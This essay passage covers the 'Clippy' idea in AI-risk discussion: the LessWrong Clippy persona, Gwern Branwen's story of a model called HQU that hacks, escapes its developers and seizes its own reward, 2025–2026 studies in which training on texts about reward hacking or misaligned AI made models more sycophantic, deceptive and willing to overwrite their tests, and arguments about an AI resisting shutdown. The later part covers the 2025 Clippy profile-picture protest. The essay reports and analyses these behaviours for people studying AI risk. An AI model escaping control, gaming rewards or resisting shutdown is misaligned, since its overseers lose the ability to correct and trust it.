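*User:Clippy* includes a list of frequently asked questions in which Clippy defines a paperclip as a wire bent inwards three times that can hold several sheets of paper without damaging them. Clippy answers "No" to both "Are you really a human?" and "Are you a joke?" Clippy also advertises the services of its humanoid robot, which can do mechanical engineering and pass for a stocky man of 24 to 35 "so long as no intense scrutiny is applied".

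The joke worked because Clippy was polite and reasonable about everything except what mattered. In one exchange in *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies*, a member asked Clippy what stopped it from murdering people it disliked. Clippy answered that they might still have "potential for improving paperclip production". The same member then asked how it would feel if it killed somebody and later learned that the victim had planned to make paperclips. Clippy said it would review its reasoning and correct any rule that had led to the mistake, as long as the correction didn't mean losing too many paperclips elsewhere. Clippy had a good practical reason to leave people alone, but only while they were useful.

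In another exchange, Clippy agreed to pay a member named Kevin about $50,000 to make 10²⁰ kilograms of paperclips over roughly fifty years. Members reported that Clippy had already paid $1,000 in real money to Yudkowsky's institute. Another member then offered to make 6 × 10²⁶ kilograms, about a hundred times the mass of the Earth, within twenty years for $2,000. A critic called the offer negligent, because the member was bargaining with the future resources of all humanity, and deceptive, because nobody could expect to keep such a promise. The member withdrew it. The exchange was silly, but it raised a serious question about whether people can bargain honestly with an agent that shares none of their values.

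Readers also used Clippy to argue about other parts of the thought experiment. One thought that calling a paperclip maximizer evil was a category error, since it resembles a virus more than a human sociopath and has no moral sense to go wrong. Another replied that anything that talks and behaves like a person is a person, and people can be evil. They also disagreed about whether a paperclip maximizer could compete with other powerful agents. One member thought it couldn't, because making paperclips wastes resources. The reply was that a sensible maximizer would put off making paperclips until it had dealt with its rivals, and would meanwhile behave much like an agent that wanted only power.

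In one thread, Clippy wrote, "I am not a threat to human values," and another user replied that a real threat would say the same. A member eventually accused Clippy's author of secretly running other accounts and lying about them, and urged everyone to vote down whatever Clippy posted.

Clippy's list of questions also defined a "clippy", without a capital, as any paperclip maximizer, with the plural "clippys". The lower case never quite caught on, but the broader use did. By January 2024, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, could put the name in the title of a LessWrong essay without explaining it. *Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024) uses it for an AI with values alien to ours. Carlsmith had noticed that some thinking about AI risk tends to treat more and more agents, including other humans, as too misaligned to trust with the future. If people differ from Clippy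 only in what they want to fill the universe with, they may end up treating everyone else much as Clippy would. For Carlsmith, being nicer also means cooperating with those who want different things and respecting their boundaries.

### Gwern's story

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) joins the two Clippys most thoroughly. It follows HQU, a model in training at the fictional company MoogleBook. HQU learns from a huge range of games, texts and computer tasks, and tries to earn as much reward as possible. One night, while its researcher is asleep, HQU forms a concept of itself as an agent in the world. It then reads an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy, which behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people and make paperclips.

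HQU is good at predicting what characters will do, and Clippy's situation resembles its own. It assigns a 0.001 percent probability to being Clippy. Later it imagines Clippy taking over the world and setting its own reward as high as it likes. This reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, so HQU begins to prefer actions that Clippy would take, such as learning to hack. It treats these choices as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability rises to 0.1 percent and keeps climbing. The model, which the story now calls Clippy, escapes from its developers and gathers enough computing power to threaten everyone.

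HQU's gamble follows the rule Horvitz proposed for office software, which is to act when the probability of a benefit is above *C* / (*B* + *C*). If the benefit *B* is a hundred thousand times the possible loss *C*, the threshold is about 0.001 percent, which is the probability HQU started with. Under this rule, the letter prompt would not have appeared, but HQU goes ahead because nothing limits the size of the reward it can imagine.

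The next step in HQU's reasoning is weaker. A choice is evidence that HQU is Clippy only to the extent that Clippy would be more likely than other models to make it. But HQU chose to hack because of the gamble, and a model that wasn't Clippy would have made the same choice if it had done the same arithmetic. So a careful reasoner would learn almost nothing about whether it was Clippy from that choice. The story still works if HQU isn't careful, or if behaving like Clippy for long enough turns it into Clippy.

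This Clippy wants a high reward, so strictly speaking it is not a paperclip maximizer. The Clippy of LessWrong had explained that real paperclip maximizers would not fool their own sensors into reporting more paperclips, since that would leave them with fewer real ones. HQU knows that its developers would call its plan cheating but, as Branwen puts it, "just doesn't care".

LessWrong commenters praised the story, but some found the technology hard to follow. One had reread the opening sections several times and still could not tell how HQU's parts fitted together, or whether the story was about a single network or a population of them. Another, LGS, objected that many of the story's links to research did not support its claims. For example, the story implies that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned to search through possible moves inside its neural network. LGS pointed out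 that programmers had built the search in separately.

A commenter named nostalgebraist replied that the built-in search serves as a teacher during training, so the network might learn to do some searching itself. LGS answered that this showed only that such learning was possible, and asked for evidence that the network could beat humans at Go without the added search. LGS was right about what the link had to prove, though the plot does not depend on MuZero. Another reader called the links a "Gish gallop", a debating trick of making more claims than anyone can check. Others thought this unfair because the links supported the steps of a single argument, and the discussion shifted to what "plausible" means.

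The thread opened with a joke that accepted the story's premise that models become what they read about. To give them something nicer to read, a commenter announced that any AI in training was far more likely to be CelestAI, a character from *My Little Pony* fan fiction who wants to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies".

### Can a model learn to misbehave by reading about it?

Two groups have since tested something close to this. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One set discussed Claude's supposed habit of reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The other said Claude never did this. Neither set demonstrated cheating, but models trained on the first became more sycophantic, reasoned more deceptively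 and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for their own code. Further training of the kind companies normally give chatbots removed the most severe behavior.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining, the earlier stage when a model first learns from a huge body of text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and varied how much of the text discussed AIs behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

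Branwen was right that models can pick up a character from what they read about AI, and, as the CelestAI joke suggested, they can pick up a better one too. But the models in the 2026 study were small by current standards, and neither experiment tested the more dramatic part of the story, in which a model risks everything for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

### What the joke hides

Neither the Office Assistant nor the maximizer responds to what people want, but the Assistant failed because it misjudged its users, while the maximizer succeeds at a goal people never wanted. Lumière's researchers thought that an assistant with better evidence about its users would interrupt them less, and they were probably right about the Office Assistant. Better evidence would not fix a maximizer, because it could know exactly what people wanted and use that knowledge to stop them from interfering.

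The name also makes the danger look easy to deal with. Harris mentioned the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who had said that if an AI made too many paperclips he would unplug it or shoot it with a shotgun. That would have worked on the Office Assistant, which had confusing settings but did nothing to protect itself. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky asks what Tyson would do if he were the one in the box, with a less intelligent creature pointing a gun at him. Tyson presumably wouldn't start by making threats. This answers Tyson only if the AI is much cleverer than the people guarding it, an assumption that the cartoon paperclip makes easy to forget.

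Clippy's face can also mislead people about the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom warned in the same 2003 paper that thinking of a superintelligence as humanlike leads to many mistakes. Clippy's expressive eyebrows invite people to imagine spite, loneliness or resentment at being retired by Microsoft, but the argument doesn't depend on the AI having any of these feelings.

### Models without a single goal

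Today's language models don't look much like maximizers. Developers train them first to predict text and then to respond to people in ways the developers approve of. The same model can write a poem, correct a spreadsheet and play a villain, and nobody can identify a single quantity that it maximizes. Bostrom's argument that an AI would protect its goal applies to one with "a clearly identified top goal". He doubted that humans have such a goal, and language models may not have one either.

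This objection applies only partly to Yudkowsky's version of the argument, which never required anyone to write down a goal. He worries that developers can't reliably choose what an AI will end up pursuing, and a system with many half-understood tendencies does little to ease that worry. An agent also needs only a task, not a permanent goal, to resist interruption, and companies now give models tasks that last for hours.

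An AI with a temporary task has much less reason to resist being switched off, though. The imaginary AI that expected to make a million paperclips lost 100,000 of them, on average, by leaving its off switch alone. An agent sent to fetch one cup of coffee, with the same 10 percent chance of being switched off, loses a tenth of a cup. A fairly weak trained habit of stopping when told to could outweigh that loss. It might not outweigh the incentive to finish a long and valuable project, particularly if training had rewarded finishing more consistently than stopping.

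## The 2025 profile-picture protest against Big Tech

In August 2025 Clippy became a symbol of harmless software. Thousands of people made the paperclip their profile picture to protest against technology companies that collect their data, train AI on it and keep control of products after selling them.

Louis Rossmann started the protest. He is an electronics technician who built a business repairing MacBooks and posted videos of the work on YouTube. He went on to campaign for the right to repair, the principle that owners and independent shops should be able to get the parts, tools and manuals they need to fix a product. On August 7 he posted a video called *Change your profile picture to clippy. I'm serious*.

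### What Rossmann argued

One of the video's main examples comes from a US Senate hearing that April on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta allegedly recorded when teenage girls deleted selfies, took this as a sign of low self-esteem and showed them beauty advertisements, according to the summary in *Clippy PFP Movement / Change Your Profile Picture to Clippy* (Hamilton, 2025). By contrast, Rossmann said, if you told Clippy you were having a bad day, it wouldn't use that to work out which advertiser to sell you to.

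Rossmann accepts that Clippy was one of the worst annoyances of its time, but argues that it had no ulterior motive. It took no data, sold nothing and would still work today on the old computer it came with. He says many current products deliberately harm their users for profit. Clippy looks good by comparison, and he says people would now welcome it and, "for all of his flaws", celebrate it "as an idol".

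The profile pictures were meant to show this to the companies. Rossmann imagined a chief executive opening Slack, the workplace chat program, and seeing 10,000 Clippys. He compared them to the masks worn in *Game of Thrones* by the Sons of the Harpy, a group fighting to bring back slavery. The masks showed a new ruler how many people were against her.

AI was only one of his targets. He also objected to companies that change the terms of a sale afterwards, disable a product until its owner pays again, make it illegal to restore what the owner bought, or delete ordinary YouTube comments while leaving up spam from sexbots. His viewers emphasized AI more. One commenter quoted by The Daily Dot wrote, "Clippy would never add AI overview to every single search result," and another said that Clippy said no to AI age verification.

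### How far it spread

Hamilton reported on August 11 that the video had passed 2 million views and that a reaction by the streamer Asmongold had added more than 830,000. On August 12 The Daily Dot put the original at 2.3 million views and more than 39,000 comments. Later that month Primetimer's *Why is Clippy everywhere?* reported 2.8 million views, 290,000 likes and 44,000 comments. The pictures appeared on YouTube, X and other platforms. A website called Be Like Clippy offered pictures to use, and the encrypted email company Tuta praised the protest as a symbol against firms that train AI on people's data and then charge them for the result.

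All these figures measure attention to the video. Nobody seems to have counted the profile pictures, which would have measured the protest better. The last set of figures shows about one like for every ten views and one comment for every 64, but some commenters must have written more than once or kept their old picture.

### Was Clippy harmless?

Rossmann's claim about data is well supported. The Assistant that Microsoft shipped kept no lasting profile of its user, and *Clippy Didn’t Spy—Today’s AI Does*, an opinion piece in the New York school newspaper The Stuyvesant Spectator, rightly stresses that it worked offline. Some supporters exaggerate, however. Wikipedia's *Draft:Clippy Campaign* (2025), an article that an editor declined to publish, claims that Clippy didn't read what people were writing. The software did read the text, since the letter prompt appeared when Word detected a salutation,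 but there is no sign that it sent the text anywhere.

Critics reply that Microsoft deserves no credit for this. In a discussion that zaknenou started on Lemmy, a network of online forums, a user named ryven wrote that Clippy "absolutely would have sold your data if there were any buyers". Microsoft may have left users' letters alone because it had no use for them. Experts supplied the probabilities in Lumière, so Microsoft didn't need millions of users' letters to build it. A language model, by contrast, learns from text, so its developer has a reason to want whatever people write.

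Yet some companies did use personal data then. BonziBuddy, a purple cartoon ape for the Windows desktop, collected information about its users and showed them advertisements, and in 2002 Consumer Reports' Web Watch called it spyware. Microsoft had a far larger audience and could have tried something similar with Clippy. It had less reason to, because it already made its money by selling Office, but users still benefited.

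zaknenou's own defense of the symbol relies on this older way of selling software. You bought a program, it ran offline, and you didn't have to keep paying for it. That is a better argument than Clippy's good character, because it doesn't require anyone to know what Microsoft would have done under other conditions. It also supports Rossmann's claim that the old computer would still run Clippy. Microsoft removed the character from Office 2007, but it couldn't reach into people's homes and remove it from the copies they already had.

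The claim that Clippy was easy to switch off is weaker, because users had trouble getting rid of it for good, especially in Office 97. The Daily Dot repeats the claim, and Walker (2025) lists it among the points in Clippy's favor. Consumer Rights Wiki, a site Rossmann founded to document companies' abuses, accuses companies of taking away users' right to say no, their ownership and their privacy. Clippy didn't take away ownership or privacy, but it was notorious for persisting after users said no.

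### Microsoft in the 1990s

A program can't have ulterior motives, so Rossmann's claim that Clippy "simply wanted to help" has to be about the people who made it. Sinofsky's account of the "guru" and the years of user testing are convincing evidence that the Office team did want to help. They also worked for a company that the US government was suing for abusing a monopoly.

The government's case was about Microsoft's efforts to protect Windows. The US Department of Justice asked an economist to examine the restrictions in Microsoft's contracts with computer makers, including the bundling of its web browser with Windows 98. In November 1999 the trial judge found that Microsoft had monopoly power and had acted to protect it, and in June 2000 he ordered the company to split in two. An appeals court threw out the split in 2001 but upheld the finding that Microsoft had broken the law to keep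 its monopoly. While the case was going on, Clippy was famous enough to make a cameo on Conan O'Brien's late-night show, according to a16z's *Clippy the Unauthorized Biography*.

Rossmann brings up the case himself, as an example of what used to get a technology company into trouble, and suggests that bundling a browser looks mild beside what Meta allegedly did to teenage girls. The comparison of offenses works, but the case conflicts with the idea of a time when companies just wanted to help, because Microsoft was already using its power to limit its customers' choices in the 1990s.

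The people who worked on Clippy could mean well while Microsoft executives negotiated contracts that a court would later condemn. In Hardcore Software's *062. Split Up Microsoft*, Sinofsky recalls that most employees didn't follow the trial from day to day. So we can learn little about Microsoft's conduct as a whole from the good intentions behind Clippy. The same is true of today's companies, where plenty of engineers presumably want to help too.

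Members of the Privacy Guides forum made a related complaint in a thread with the same title as the video, *Change your profile picture to clippy. I'm serious*. One recalled fighting with Clippy when it was new and argued that Microsoft had forced a bad design into a product that would sell anyway. Another replied that such experiments were annoying but that companies sincerely thought they were helpful or cool, whereas products now seem to have a "slimy ulterior motive".

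Much of this quarrel comes from confusion over what people were praising. Complaints about Clippy strengthen Rossmann's point if Clippy is a low standard that today's companies fail to meet, but count against him if it is a model to copy. His video mostly treats Clippy as a low standard, but the text of the Be Like Clippy site (notreeceharris, *be clippy*) calls for a movement "to make companies more like Clippy", which anyone who used Office in 1998 could reasonably object to.

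### Whose interests the software serves

The claim that today's companies harm people on purpose is the hardest to prove. The story about deleted selfies is an allegation, and most of Rossmann's other examples could have more ordinary explanations. In *Clippy's New Purpose*, Turner describes adopting the paperclip after Google announced it would end smart features on an older Nest thermostat that Turner had already paid for. Turner admits that Google may have had sound technical and business reasons, or may have wanted to sell new thermostats. The Stuyvesant Spectator also supports the protest and accepts that companies improve their technology to make it more useful, but it objects to how they collect the data.

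Rossmann doesn't need to prove malice, though, only that a company gains at its user's expense. The selfie allegation is a good example because it involves an inference much like Lumière's. Lumière estimated from users' pauses whether they needed help, in order to decide whether to offer advice. Meta allegedly estimated from a deleted photograph whether a girl felt bad about her looks, which would have been valuable to an advertiser.

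Adjusting Horvitz's arithmetic shows the difference. In the invented example of the letter prompt, each appearance lost the average user 3.7 seconds, so a program that considered only the user would not have shown it. If the company earns money from each appearance and values that income at 5 seconds of the user's time, it calculates a net gain of 1.3 seconds and shows the prompt. More accurate guesses about users don't fix this, and may help the company find the moments when an interruption earns the most.

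The complaint has changed since the 1990s. Clippy's critics wanted software that was better at working out what they needed, while many of the protesters think that software already infers too much about them and uses the information for somebody else's benefit. This criticism could apply even to an assistant that is excellent at writing letters. But a capable assistant doesn't have to send its user's data away. *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that in 2025 the engineer Felix Rieseberg released a version of Clippy, styled after Office 97, that runs a language model on the user's own computer.

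### Does changing a picture do anything?

Many of Rossmann's sympathizers thought the protest was slacktivism, an easy gesture that lets people feel they have acted. In the Lemmy discussion, one user compared it to the "Bob" protest on YouTube, in which commenters posted a figure made of typed characters, often with a tank, after Google forced them to have accounts on its social network, Google+. Google+ failed, but anyone who wants a YouTube profile still needs a Google account. Neither this user nor another who replied credited Bob with changing anything. The first argued that companies would respond only if people left. The second said that Google had failed in its main aim of rivaling Facebook, but had used the Google+ period to combine what it knew about people from its separate products.

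Rossmann answered the objection on August 11 in a second video, *You Changed Your Profile to Clippy: Now What?* He agreed that the picture was only a first step. He saw apathy as the main obstacle and thought it came from feeling alone, so people first needed to see that others shared their complaint, and then to act together. He also argued that minds have to change before laws do, and that laws go unenforced without continued public pressure.

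He then asked for more demanding actions. Viewers could add evidence of companies' behavior to the Consumer Rights Wiki to support arguments for repair laws, and employees could object at work. In one of his examples, a company wanted to stop customers from returning a smart device to its older software so that it could later put features behind a paywall. A single employee who speaks up at the right meeting might prevent that, which a YouTube comment is unlikely to do.

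This helps explain the Slack example, in which the 10,000 Clippys on a chief executive's screen would belong mostly to the company's own staff, who are harder to ignore than strangers and can refuse to build things. But the protest mainly caught on among YouTube viewers, and there are no reports of a large company's Slack filling up with Clippy profile pictures.

Some evidence supports the claim about loneliness. Nikophos, who promoted the protest on Lemmy, called the picture "performative" and Clippy a flawed choice, but found the solidarity in the video's comments comforting. A member of the Privacy Guides forum suggested that Rossmann had chosen an easy task after asking viewers in a livestream to phone Visa about the censorship of games, which few seemed to do. Almost nobody had used Clippy as a profile picture before, so the new ones would at least be easy to recognize as support.

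### What became of it

The protest is not known to have changed any company or law. In August 2025 Primetimer reported that none of the technology companies had responded publicly, and the declined Wikipedia article said that no law or terms of service had changed. Two months later Microsoft hid the paperclip inside Copilot as a joke, which suggests that the company didn't find the symbol very threatening.

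The protest had faded from most news by 2026, though people still remembered it. When Tom's Hardware marked the twenty-fifth anniversary of Clippy's retirement that April, it attributed fondness for Clippy to "rose-tinted retro spectacles" and left out the campaign. A reader complained about the omission. The article also mentioned a Microsoft plan that should make Copilot appear less often in Windows, but described it as part of an effort to improve the system's performance and reliability.

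Rossmann's wiki, which existed before the protest, had 1,222 articles and 183 active contributors in March 2026. Some of those contributors may have joined because of Clippy, but the totals can't show how many.

The right to repair has made more progress, though the Clippy protest played no visible part in it. Bode and Moody report in *right to repair* that the Federal Trade Commission settled a lawsuit over repairs with the tractor maker John Deere in July 2026. By September, Bode reports in *repair*, eight states had passed repair laws, and a company called Acme Revival had brought the first lawsuits under Colorado's, against three makers of electronic equipment. Colorado had passed the last of its three repair laws in 2024, and the commission had sued John Deere in January 2025, seven months before the protest began.
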